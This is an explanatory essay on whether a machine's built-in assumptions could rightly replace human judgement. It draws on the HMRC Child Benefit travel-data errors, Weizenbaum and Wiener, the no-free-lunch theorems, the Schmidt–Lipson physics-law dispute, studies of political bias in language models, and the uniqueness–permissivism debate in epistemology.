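# Whether a machine's built-in worldview could be treated as beyond question and replace human judgement

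## The worry and the claims it contains

Organisations use computer systems to analyse data about benefit claims, loans, medical scans and criminal cases, and they often act on the results. People have long worried that a machine's conclusion will be taken as the only correct reading of the facts, and that human views will then no longer count. Here, a machine's worldview means the categories, assumptions, preferences and goals that it gets from its designers or training data and that shape its conclusions. A machine can have a worldview in this sense without being conscious. The worry raises the questions of whether anyone could have good reason to treat such a worldview as beyond question and let it replace human judgement, and whether people might do so without good reason.

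### A disagreement over flight records

In the autumn of 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, wrote to Simon Pilbrow, a father of two from Staines-upon-Thames in England. The letter said that HMRC had no record of his return from a trip abroad and had stopped his Child Benefit, a state payment to people bringing up children. The trip was a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023, and Pilbrow had flown out of Heathrow and back into it. According to The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, HMRC asked him to complete a 12-page form.

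The letter resulted from an automated check in which HMRC matched its list of claimants against airline data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find people who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. The aim was reasonable, since claims that continue after people move abroad are one of the most common sources of fraud and error in the benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). By October 2025 HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the press release that accompanied the report, says that more than 8,000 people who were entitled to the money lost it without warning.

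Pilbrow and HMRC could have agreed on every entry in the file, which recorded a flight out and no flight back. HMRC's process took this as a sign that the family had left the country, while Pilbrow, who knew he had come home, had every reason to think the file was incomplete. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes Sharna Vincent's case, which shows the same gap between a record and its meaning. Her family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. Two years later, HMRC wrote to her about the trip.

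A machine's conclusion prevails by default when it takes effect unless somebody overturns it. In the first rollout, HMRC stopped payments and left parents to prove that they lived in Britain. Since March 2026, it has given them a month to do so before suspending payments. This is much kinder to families, but the claimant still bears the burden of proof.

### What the terms mean

An interpretation of data is a claim about what the data show, as distinct from the numbers or matches a computer produces from them. For example, a computer might match records and find no return flight on file for a family. The conclusion that the family lives abroad is an interpretation, and it needs further assumptions, for instance that the airline records are complete.

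HMRC's changes to the process show where a worldview enters. The 2024 pilot included an early check against Pay As You Earn, the system through which British employers deduct tax from wages. Somebody on a British payroll probably lives in Britain. HMRC dropped that check for the 2025 rollout, and far more eligible claimants lost their payments as a result. Both versions used the same kind of travel data, but the later one relied more heavily on a missing return flight alone. The process also involved a preference, because any such process must balance the risk of paying people who have emigrated against the risk of cutting off people who have not, and flight records cannot determine the right balance. The National Audit Office told HMRC to be clear in future about how much risk it is willing to accept.

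Judgement, in the ordinary sense, is working out what to believe or do when no rule settles which considerations matter or how much weight each should get. A caseworker uses judgement when she telephones a family and decides whether their account is coherent. An epistemic authority ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge) is a source so much better placed than you on some subject that you have special reason to believe what it tells you about it. A source can be an authority on one subject and not on another. A national database may be an authority on which of several million claimants might have emigrated, but Simon Pilbrow is better placed to know whether he came back from Vienna.

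Trust also differs from reliance. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, as people do with a thermostat. Trust, as many philosophers use the word, adds an expectation that the other party will take your interests seriously and answer for a failure. Patients who trust a doctor in this sense are let down by negligence, not merely disappointed as they would be by a broken thermostat. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior civil servants, drew a similar contrast in a 1980 newspaper column. The column is reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), a collection by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to digital technology. Kalfon wrote that people give their confidence to leaders whom they judge to have the right qualities, and he asked whether they owed blind confidence to supposedly infallible machines. He also noted that computers could derive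 new information about people from what they had supplied, so a citizen might one day have to answer for facts he had neither given nor suspected. Forty-five years later, the families in the HMRC case were in roughly that position.

### Dubarle, Wiener and Weizenbaum

The idea of handing public decisions to a machine is about as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener on control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, discussed what he called the *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Hardly any real computers existed at the time, as Triclot points out in *La machine à gouverner* (2010), a history of the article and its reception.

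Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect figures on production and markets, combine them with an account of average human psychology, and work out how a situation would most probably develop. Its predictions about human affairs could only be probable, but he did not see this as a barrier, since anti-aircraft predictors already estimated where a pilot under fire would fly next. He also thought it feasible for a machine to choose the best decision, because a machine could in principle play chess. He compared government to the games that the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed, except that government has incomplete rules and many players. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game, and could leave everyone else to choose between ruin and co-operation with the plan without using violence.

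He then gave a reason for doubt, which was that the rules of human affairs change over time, partly because people react to the results. He cited the failure of the Gallup poll in that year's American presidential election. Dubarle could find only two conditions that would keep the predictions stable. Either most people stay unaware of what is going on and skilled players exploit their ignorance, or people willingly leave their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. The usual case for deferring to a machine is that it predicts well, but Dubarle's machine predicts well only once people have stopped acting on their own judgement.

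Wiener quoted the article at length and answered it in *The Human Use of Human Beings: Cybernetics and Society* (1950, revised 1954). He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. That remark was about the machines of his day and carries little weight now, but his main point does not depend on it. He feared that one group of people would use such machines to increase its control over the rest, or that leaders would adopt political techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. By that standard, he wrote, policy-makers on both sides of the Cold War who applied game theory mechanically were already a sort of governing machine.

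Wiener also asked what people would need to know before letting a machine decide how they should act. A machine that cannot learn carries out its instructions literally, and he compared it to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn need not reach decisions its owners would have made or would accept. In both cases he wanted people to examine the principles behind the machine's decisions beforehand, and he held that they stay responsible for the choice whether or not they do.

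Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what a user typed and turning the words into questions. Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum was startled at how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

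In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) worried about verdicts that nobody can dispute. Mathlab, an early system for doing mathematics, rested on explicit theories, so a user who rejected one of its results was, programming errors aside, disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics and could argue about that. The large military and government systems of the time, by contrast, were patchworks of techniques, put together over years by teams who had since moved on. Weizenbaum argued that because nobody left understood the whole system, there was no longer a theory to dispute or a person to hold responsible. He compared this with his father's habit of settling arguments by saying "it is written". In that case, Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author, infer the author's values and disagree.

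Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, bases its argument on the contrast between those two activities. A short summary from the Social Science Research Council, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains the contrast as the difference between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation that somebody can eventually program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which can consider things that have no mathematical form, such as emotions. Weizenbaum did not deny that computers could produce legal or psychiatric verdicts, or that some of these might be correct. He objected that a computer would reach them, in a passage that Berry quotes, "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

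That objection does not depend on machines being unintelligent. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reviewed the book as if it did. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) points to a page where the book sets no upper limit on the intelligence a computer could reach. The book's main point, he wrote, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics. The two men also disagreed about therapy by machine. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum feared that it would teach patients to regard themselves as objects, and he doubted that such a result should be called a cure. The crux is whether a good outcome is all that matters, or whether it also matters how a decision is made and what it does to the people subject to it.

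The weak spot in Weizenbaum's position is his concept of judgement. In *Wisdom and Machines*, a largely admiring review, Angus (1979) complains that Weizenbaum's book describes the defects of calculation at length but hardly explains what judgement is. The complaint is fair, because if judgement is only whatever calculation leaves out, nobody can check whether a person exercises it well or whether a task needs it.

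### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets out in full the case for letting a machine replace human judgement. Put as an explicit argument, it has five steps:

1. The machine's analysis adds no view of its own.
2. The data and the question together fix one correct interpretation.
3. The machine can reach that interpretation so surely that no challenge could succeed.
4. A person should replace their own judgement with that of a more accurate source.
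5. Whoever knows better should decide.

The steps are separate claims, and none of them establishes the next. Even if the machine adds nothing to the data, the data might support two readings, as a missing return flight does. If they support only one, the machine might miss it. A machine that never missed it would settle what is true, but it would take a further argument to show that people should set their own reasons aside rather than count the machine's verdict as one more reason, even a very strong one. And even if Pilbrow's caseworker ought to believe whatever the matching program reports, HMRC's power to stop a payment comes from legislation, and a program run by someone else would not gain that power by being more accurate.

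A defender of the machine does not need all five claims. The claims about neutrality, a single correct interpretation and certainty support the idea that a verdict is beyond question. A defender could drop these three, admit that the system has assumptions and makes mistakes, and still argue that people should defer to it and let it decide because it makes fewer mistakes than they do. This modest version is harder to answer. Critics often stop after showing that a machine has a worldview, but this does not refute the modest version, because human analysts have worldviews too. Its defender still has to answer the questions about deference and the right to decide. McCarthy's remark about therapy comes close to this version, and Weizenbaum picks the right point to dispute in his reply, which is whether accuracy or success is the only thing at stake.

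### Whether people would treat a machine this way

Everything so far concerns what would justify handing judgement to a machine. Whether people and institutions would do so is a separate question, which only evidence about their behaviour can answer. They could treat a machine's verdict as final even if all five steps were false, or ignore an excellent machine. Weizenbaum recognised this difference in 1972, when he wrote that most of the harm computers might do depends more on the properties people attribute to them than on what computers can or cannot actually do.

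In the Child Benefit case, the automated reading prevailed in thousands of homes without HMRC having to believe that its matching was infallible or that flight records have only one meaning. It was enough that officials removed a check, made no formal risk assessment of their decisions, and set up a process that stopped payments before asking questions. The National Audit Office found that they had taken key decisions without sufficient scrutiny. Claimants then had to get through long forms and a telephone service that handled more than 22,500 calls between August 2025 and February 2026. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. The reading could be overturned, and HMRC began to repair the process within weeks. By contrast, British courts had earlier convicted Post Office branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software, and many of those verdicts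 stood for years.

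## What assumptions a data-analysing machine contains

The case for letting a machine replace human judgement starts from the claim that its analysis adds no assumptions to the data. Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired* magazine, made a bold version of this claim in *The End of Theory* (2008). Scientists traditionally form a hypothesis, build a model and test it, and every model leaves something out. Anderson argued that enormous datasets made this procedure obsolete, because statistical algorithms running on large enough computer clusters could find patterns without a hypothesis. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote. His main example was Google, which ranked web pages by the links pointing to them, without a theory of what makes a page good.

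The strongest version of this argument is that people's theories of human behaviour are often wrong and tend to suit the people who hold them. A method that uses no such theory cannot repeat that theory's mistakes, and anyone can check its predictions against what happens. Part of this argument has held up well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers gave up specialised tools, such as hand-designed features for recognising images, in favour of general neural networks, which learn their own features from examples. The builders of these networks put in much less knowledge of each subject than their predecessors did.

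But a method can lack a theory of its subject and still have assumptions. Google's ranking treated a link as a sign of quality, which is an assumption about why people link to things. Anderson's best scientific example also relies on an assumption. The biologist J. Craig Venter had sequenced DNA from the ocean and the air, and Anderson wrote that a sequence unlike any other in the database must represent a new species. That conclusion needs a rule for how different two sequences must be to count as coming from different species, and collecting more sequences does not provide one.

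Sætra (2018), in *Science as a Vocation in the Era of Big Data*, grants that large-scale data analysis is more objective than people in some ways, since the calculation is mechanical and unaffected by anyone's mood or discretion. Sætra objects that people build these systems, adjust them, choose where to apply them and interpret the results, and that their values can enter at each stage. People also need some idea of what matters before they can decide what to measure. A system that learns only from past records has to assume that the future will resemble the past, so its recommendations tend to preserve existing arrangements. If an employer used to discriminate against women, deleting the gender column from its records does not remove the pattern, because other columns reveal who the women are.

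*Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism* suggests why the claim of neutrality appeals to people. In it, McQuillan compares data science with the Neoplatonism that influenced Copernicus and Galileo, a belief in a hidden mathematical order more real than anything the senses show. In his account, people credit data science with revealing such an order, and they find this picture more compelling than the actual results. This theory explains the method's prestige but doesn't show that any prediction is wrong. McQuillan himself says machine learning can add a lot of value in a carefully designed tool for clinical decisions, and Galileo's belief in mathematical order served physics very well. The trouble comes when people rank the mathematics so far above experience that a patient's or a claimant's own account can no longer count as evidence against it.

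### Where the assumptions enter

Suppose a group of clinics has 10,000 patients and enough nurses to visit 500 of them regularly at home. The managers want a computer to predict which patients need the visits.

The machine will learn from what the clinics have recorded, such as appointments, prescriptions and test results. A patient who cannot get to a clinic leaves few records and may look healthy. In *The Nooscope manifested*, Pasquinelli and Joler (2020) describe four steps in making a training dataset: an event produces information, an instrument captures it, somebody organises it into a format, and somebody labels it. Pasquinelli and Joler conclude that raw data do not exist, because people's work and choices enter along the way. In the clinics, a pain becomes a data point only after the patient has reported it, a doctor has taken it seriously and someone has typed in a code.

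The managers then need categories. The records have no column for "needs care", so they might count a patient as needing care if he or she was admitted to hospital as an emergency within the following year. This leaves out people in constant pain who are never admitted as emergencies, and includes people whose admission no nurse could have prevented. Labels can be much worse. Pasquinelli and Joler describe ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures that became the standard test for image recognition. Its makers took their categories from an existing dictionary-like database and paid online workers a few cents per task to apply them. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen later found that the categories for pictures of people included "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person". A program that reproduced this label accurately would have scored well on the test.

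The designers next choose the quantity to optimise. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it until some measure of error is as small as possible. The clinics could train theirs to predict emergency admissions or spending on each patient. A model that predicts spending perfectly will put a very ill person who rarely gets treatment near the bottom of the list, because that person costs little. The clinics may still be drawn to spending because the bills are complete. The designers also have to decide how many wasted visits are as bad as one missed patient and, if they want errors to fall fairly on different groups, which measure of fairness to use.

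Inductive bias comes in with the learning method. This is the set of assumptions by which a method prefers one generalisation to others that fit the same data. A common choice for a task like this is logistic regression, which gives each patient a score

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ might be the patient's age and number of past admissions, and training sets b and the weights w₁ and w₂. It then turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of 4 gives 0.98. In this simple form, the method assumes that ten extra years of age add the same amount to the score for everyone, however often they have been in hospital. McQuillan uses the same method to separate malignant from benign tumours, and he points out that its S-shaped curve is a mathematically reasonable choice with no basis in how tumours actually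 grow.

Finally, the wording of the output can contain assumptions. Suppose the model gives a patient a probability of 0.31. The nurse's screen could show "31% chance of emergency admission", "high risk" or "needs a visit". "Needs a visit" assumes that a visit would help, which the model never estimated. It also relies on a cut-off that depends on the number of nurses. If the clinics hired 500 more nurses, hundreds more patients would be labelled "needs a visit" without any change in their health.

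The clinics have to make these choices, and none of them is a mistake. Other competent analysts with the same records would make some of them differently.

### Why no learning method can do without a bias

Designers cannot get rid of the inductive bias, even by using a method meant to rely only on the data. The no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show this. For example, two yes-or-no facts about a patient, written as two bits, give four possible inputs. A computer is given the right answer for three of them and has to predict the fourth.

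| Over 75 | Lives alone | Needed care | Rule A: either fact is enough | Rule B: exactly one fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | not shown | yes | no |

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four inputs, and only two of them, rule A and rule B, fit the three known labels. They disagree about the fourth input. Predicting "yes" is right only if A is true, and predicting "no" is right only if B is true, so either prediction scores one half when averaged over the two rules. A method that gives "yes" a probability of q does no better, because its expected error is 1 − q under A and q under B, which also averages one half. Any other three labels would also have left two rules that disagree about the fourth input, so every method scores one half on that input when averaged over all sixteen rules.

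Most people would choose rule A without hesitation, since an old person who lives alone presumably needs more help. That is sensible, but it comes from knowing something about old age, and nothing in the three rows supports it. Suppose instead that the columns recorded whether a patient took each of two drugs, and "yes" meant the patient recovered. A doctor who saw the same pattern would be far less confident about the fourth row, because drugs that work separately can be dangerous together. Logistic regression would predict "yes" in both cases, because it can only separate the two classes with a straight line, and no straight line fits rule B.

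The same reasoning applies to how analysts choose between methods. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists with the same list of favourite methods. Both test the methods on data held back from training, then one uses the method that did best and the other uses the one that did worst. Over all possible problems, the second scientist wins as often as the first when wins are weighted by size. Wolpert argues that choosing the first approach therefore depends on an assumption about which problems the world contains, and that nobody has managed to write this assumption down. He does not recommend the second approach and says it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it.

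The obvious reply is that real problems are not a random sample of all possible ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that averaging over every labelling equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. On that assumption, the next label is a fifty-fifty guess however many examples you have seen, so all methods do equally badly. They see no reason to accept the assumption and think Wolpert should give one. Wolpert answers that he uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and does not claim that it describes the world.

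Goldblum and colleagues give evidence that real datasets have simple structure and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. They measure a dataset's complexity by the length of the shortest program that could produce it in a fixed programming language. Real datasets compress a great deal, whereas the chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. To test the networks, they rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into the shape of images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones. Even untrained language models, with random settings, gave higher probability to simple continuations of a sequence of numbers.

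Both replies refute the idea that all methods are equally good, but both concede that methods are not neutral. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any method which goes from data alone to a conclusion must have an inductive bias. They propose treating standard methods as having two inputs, the data and a model that states the analyst's assumptions. A mathematician can then prove that the method does well relative to the model. For the clinics, this could mean a guarantee of getting close to the best straight-line rule, given data from enough patients, but no guarantee that a straight-line rule is any good. Goldblum and colleagues explain the success of neural networks by a preference for simplicity, which is itself a bias. A defender of the machine can reasonably say that this bias suits the world we live in, but that is a claim about the world, which people can test and dispute.

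### A program that found physical laws

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University reported an apparent counterexample. They used motion tracking to record several devices from undergraduate physics, including a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hung from the end of another and can move chaotically. Their program combined symbols such as plus, times and sine into random equations, kept the ones that scored best against the measurements, and recombined them over many rounds. It arrived at the equation for the double pendulum's energy and, according to the paper, did so "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

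It was hard to distinguish a law from a triviality. Infinitely many expressions stay constant as a pendulum swings but are meaningless, such as sin²x + cos²x, which always equals 1. Schmidt and Lipson therefore needed a criterion for an interesting equation. Their program calculated from the measurements how one variable changed relative to another, calculated the same ratio from each candidate equation, and favoured the equations for which the two ratios matched.

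Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined this criterion and found that the formula given for more complex systems could not have worked, because it awards every equation the same score. They then reconstructed what the program had probably used. For a position x and its velocity v, one version of the reconstructed criterion rewards an equation f when

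a · ∂f/∂v + v · ∂f/∂x is close to 0,

where a is the acceleration and ∂f/∂v is the rate at which f changes if only v changes. The energy of a system satisfies this condition as a consequence of Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century formulation of mechanics. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the condition comes down to Newton's second law in some cases. Hillar and Sommer concluded that the physics had entered through the criterion and that the claim of no prior knowledge appeared to be false. They submitted the comment to *Science*, which had published the original paper, and the journal rejected it.

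The amount of physics in the condition depends on the number of moving parts. With a single position and velocity, the condition is only that f stays constant as the object moves, and someone could look for constants without knowing Hamilton's work. With several moving parts, the condition is stricter. For f to stay constant, the changes in it from all the parts only need to add up to zero, but this criterion requires each position to balance with its own velocity. Hamilton's equations give a reason to expect that, at least in suitable coordinates, but a person who knew no mechanics would have no reason to. So if the reconstruction is right, the objection is strongest for the double pendulum, which was the most impressive result.

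Schmidt and Lipson's own paper describes other ways people shaped the outcome. The choice of variables affected the kind of law the program found. Given only positions, it found that a pendulum moves in a circle. Given velocities, it found energy laws, and given accelerations, it found equations of motion. When they removed sine and cosine from the available symbols, it built an approximation from powers of the angle. When they supplied only data from chaotic swings, it settled on the conservation of angular momentum, which is only roughly true of a double pendulum. Each run produced a list of about ten equations, and the researchers picked the final one by hand.

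An analysis is unassisted if no person steers the choices made between receiving the data and stating the conclusion. This one was not, because someone chose the law from the list by hand. That choice would have been easy to automate, since the correct law always sat at the point on the list where accuracy suddenly jumped. But Schmidt and Lipson would still have supplied the variables, the symbols and the criterion, so even an unassisted analysis can depend on what people decided before it started. This barely diminishes the achievement, because nobody gave the program the energy equation, and different measurements would have led it to a different one.

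### What a proof of correctness leaves out

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith explained the limits of such proofs in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which he wrote for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The people assessing the threat doubted it, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen.

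Smith asks whether a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof compares a program with a specification of what it should achieve, and people write both. He gives the example of a program that has to find two numbers whose product is a given number C. Given 14, you would expect 2 and 7. But a program that always answers 1 and C could be proved correct, because it meets the specification. If the engineer adds that neither number may be 1, the program could answer −1 and −14. Smith concludes that "correctness" is a misleading word here and suggests "relative consistency".

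Smith's deeper argument is that no theory establishes how a program's model relates to the world. Designers simplify the world into a model and write both the specification and the program in its terms. A model for giving drugs might include the patient's weight but leave out their taste in music. Logic can establish only how the program relates to the model. The Thule system's model did not include moonrise, so the designers would probably have left it out of the specification too, and a flawless proof would not have revealed the omission. Simulations wouldn't have helped, because they use the same kind of model. The clinics have the same problem if they treat spending as a measure of need. HMRC had it too, since proving that its program matched travel records exactly as specified would not have supplied the missing record of Simon Pilbrow's return flight.

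The computer scientist Peter Ladkin disputes part of this in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He agrees that a proof does not generally guarantee that a program will do what people intend, and says that almost everyone in software engineering accepts this. But he rejects Smith's further claim that every abstraction does some violence to its subject. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the real one in some respects, but the number five is a true description of a bowl with five oranges in it, even though it leaves out their colour. Ladkin argues that engineers can prove that a system does a purely mathematical task properly, provided that the hardware works. He allows that Smith's doubt may be appropriate for a system that simulates how a patient absorbs a drug.

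Ladkin is right that leaving things out is different from getting things wrong. But this is a better defence of calculators than of systems that judge illness, fraud or danger, where what the designers left out may be what matters. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, reached a similar view from studying accidents. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

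Smith applies his argument to people as well, since human thinking also relies on partial models. The argument therefore gives no general reason to prefer a person's judgement to a machine's. In 1960, it helped that the people at Thule's headquarters knew where Khrushchev was, a fact the radar system had no way to represent.

### The values of language models

A large language model learns from a vast amount of text to produce more text, and it can answer in prose where the clinics' model gives a number. Its assumptions can therefore show in which facts it mentions first, whom its answers blame and what it calls a war. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes a method for detecting such assumptions in analyses of international conflicts. The method compares a model's answers for different countries and scores the differences on five dimensions: framing, severity, argumentation, normative reasoning and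 attribution. Invented countries and countries without a recent conflict serve as controls, which help to separate how a model treats real rivals from the effects of the question itself.

Models from different developers give different moral assessments. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024, published in a journal in January 2026), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked a range of popular models to describe many politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then identified the moral judgements in the descriptions. Models from different regions differed in their judgements, and American models differed from one another, mainly over progressive values. The same model also judged people differently in different languages.

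Other studies have also found large effects of language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, including the war in Ukraine, Kashmir and the Aegean islands dispute between Greece and Turkey. Of the several changes to the instructions it tried, switching the language was the most effective at shifting a model's stance. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) questioned 14 models in English, French and Chinese and scored how far each one favoured China and France, with zero as neutral. Qwen, a Chinese model, already scored +2.91 for China in English, which left little room for a higher score in Chinese. The model from the French company Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French, and no other model that had been through the later stage of training favoured France in any of the three languages.

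How much bias researchers find depends on what they measure. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured bias in how models treat politicians, countries and companies. Language affected the strength of the bias but not its direction. The larger, more capable models were more biased than the smaller ones.

The researchers disagree about where the dispositions come from. Developers first train a model on huge collections of text (pretraining), then use examples and ratings to teach it how to respond (post-training). The study of 24 issues tentatively attributes the dispositions to the pretraining text, because the answers change so much with the language. The study with the China and France scores attributes the bias to post-training. In the bias audit, however, models trained to follow instructions had an average bias score of 0.346, against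 0.432 for models without that training, which suggests that post-training reduces bias. These findings may both be right, since post-training could shrink the differences in how a model treats most people and countries while tilting it towards one country. Whatever the cause, the same system can give a different verdict in French, and that matters more to someone who wants a neutral verdict.

Some developers publish the values they try to instil. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models was a list of principles in plain English, some adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from sources such as Apple's terms of service. During training, a model compared pairs of possible answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and the company used these choices to train the model further. Anyone can read such a document and disagree with it, much as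 Weizenbaum could disagree with what "is written". But it describes only what the developer intended, and tests like the ones above are needed to show what the model does.

"Trained in" describes a language model's worldview more accurately than "programmed in". The model's dispositions do result from people's choices about texts, ratings and principles, and those people could have chosen differently. But "programmed" also suggests that somebody wrote the dispositions down, or at least knew about them, which is often false. Mistral's model can favour France in French without anyone at the company having written a rule to that effect. Baichuan, another Chinese model in the same comparison, became slightly less favourable to China when the questions were in Chinese, which its developer is unlikely to have programmed. This difference makes faulty assumptions harder to find. In the Child Benefit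 case, auditors could find the faulty assumption by looking at which checks HMRC had included and which it had dropped. To find one in a language model, they have to put thousands of questions to it, in several languages, and they may still not ask the one that would have exposed it.

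## Whether data have one correct interpretation

The next argument for the machine is that the data and the question together determine one correct interpretation. If that were true, a machine's built-in assumptions might do little harm, because any good enough system would reach that interpretation whatever its designers had assumed.

The claim that data have one correct interpretation gets much of its appeal from a more modest claim, that there is a truth about the matter. Whether the evidence supports one rational conclusion about that truth is a separate question, and so is whether a procedure could find that conclusion from the data alone. Simon Pilbrow's family either came home from Vienna in 2023 or stayed abroad, and no analysis can change which. An official who has only the travel file must still decide how strongly a missing return flight suggests emigration. One careful official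 might be 60% confident that the family emigrated, and another 80%. The fact that the family is in only one place does not show that either official is reasoning badly.

Even if exactly one degree of confidence were rational, a program that had only the family's file could not work it out. The answer would depend on how often airlines fail to record a passenger and how often families who fly out for a holiday never come back, and neither figure is in the file.

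### Uniqueness and permissivism

Uniqueness is the philosophical view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to a claim. Permissivism is the view that evidence sometimes supports more than one. The attitude may be belief, disbelief or suspended judgement, or it may be a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Julia Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, traces the present debate to Roger White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), a defence of uniqueness. A single case in which the evidence allows two rational attitudes would refute uniqueness, however sparse or complicated that evidence is. A permissivist can therefore agree that 0.5 is the only rational credence that a fair coin will land heads.

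Permissivists usually start from disagreements among competent people. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and jurors who sat through the same trial disagree about guilt. Alvin Goldman pointed out that such people rarely share all their evidence, since each juror brings a lifetime of other experience to the case. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, replies that this cannot explain every dispute, because palaeontologists get nearly all their relevant evidence from books and papers, which they can share. If everything else they had learned, such as the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, counted as evidence about dinosaurs, nobody could say that a palaeontologist has more of it than a philosopher. But Julia Smith cites Nathan Ballantyne's caution that people who call such a disagreement reasonable may be judging only that the jurors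 are sensible, which doesn't guarantee that both reached a rational verdict in this case.

Schoenfield also argues that uniqueness requires too much precision. If uniqueness is true, seeing some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black, while seeing one fewer does not. General principles of reasoning, such as preferring the best explanation, seem far too imprecise to determine that number. A defender of uniqueness can reply that the rational response to vague evidence is a range of credences, such as 0.4 to 0.6. But such a range has exact endpoints, and something would have to determine those too.

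White's simplest argument for uniqueness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is rational to believe a claim only if the evidence supports it.
2. One body of evidence cannot support both a claim and its denial.
3. So one body of evidence cannot make it rational to believe the claim and also rational to believe its denial.

Permissivists reject the second premise as it stands, because they think evidence supports a claim only relative to a way of weighing it. Schoenfield calls a way of weighing evidence a set of epistemic standards, meaning a rule that a person uses to form attitudes from evidence and expects to lead to the truth. A single set of standards never supports both a claim and its denial, but two people might have different standards, both reasonable, that lead them to opposite conclusions.

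White also argued that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose one pill would make you believe that a defendant is guilty and another that she is innocent. If you knew you had taken one at random, you could not go on trusting the belief it gave you. White thought that anyone who believes the evidence permits either verdict is in the same position, since reasoning would be no better a guide to the truth than the pill. Schoenfield replies that a person regards her own standards as the most likely to lead to the truth, so she expects reasoning to be more reliable than a random pill. She cannot prove that her standards are best without relying on them, but neither can a defender of uniqueness. Julia Smith, drawing on David Christensen, argues that this reply requires the person to think that others with the same evidence are fully rational and yet less likely to be right than she is, as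 if she had some route to the truth besides responding rationally to the evidence.

Thomas Kelly's *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2013) suggests why rational standards might differ. William James had observed that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals, and Kelly thinks people may reasonably weigh them differently. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false belief costs c, and suspending judgement is worth 0. If a claim has probability p, believing it has an expected value of

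p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). Someone for whom an error is exactly as bad as a truth is good (c = 1) should believe anything more than 50% likely. Someone for whom an error is four times as bad (c = 4) should wait until the claim is more than 80% likely. At 70%, the first person should believe the claim and the second should suspend judgement.

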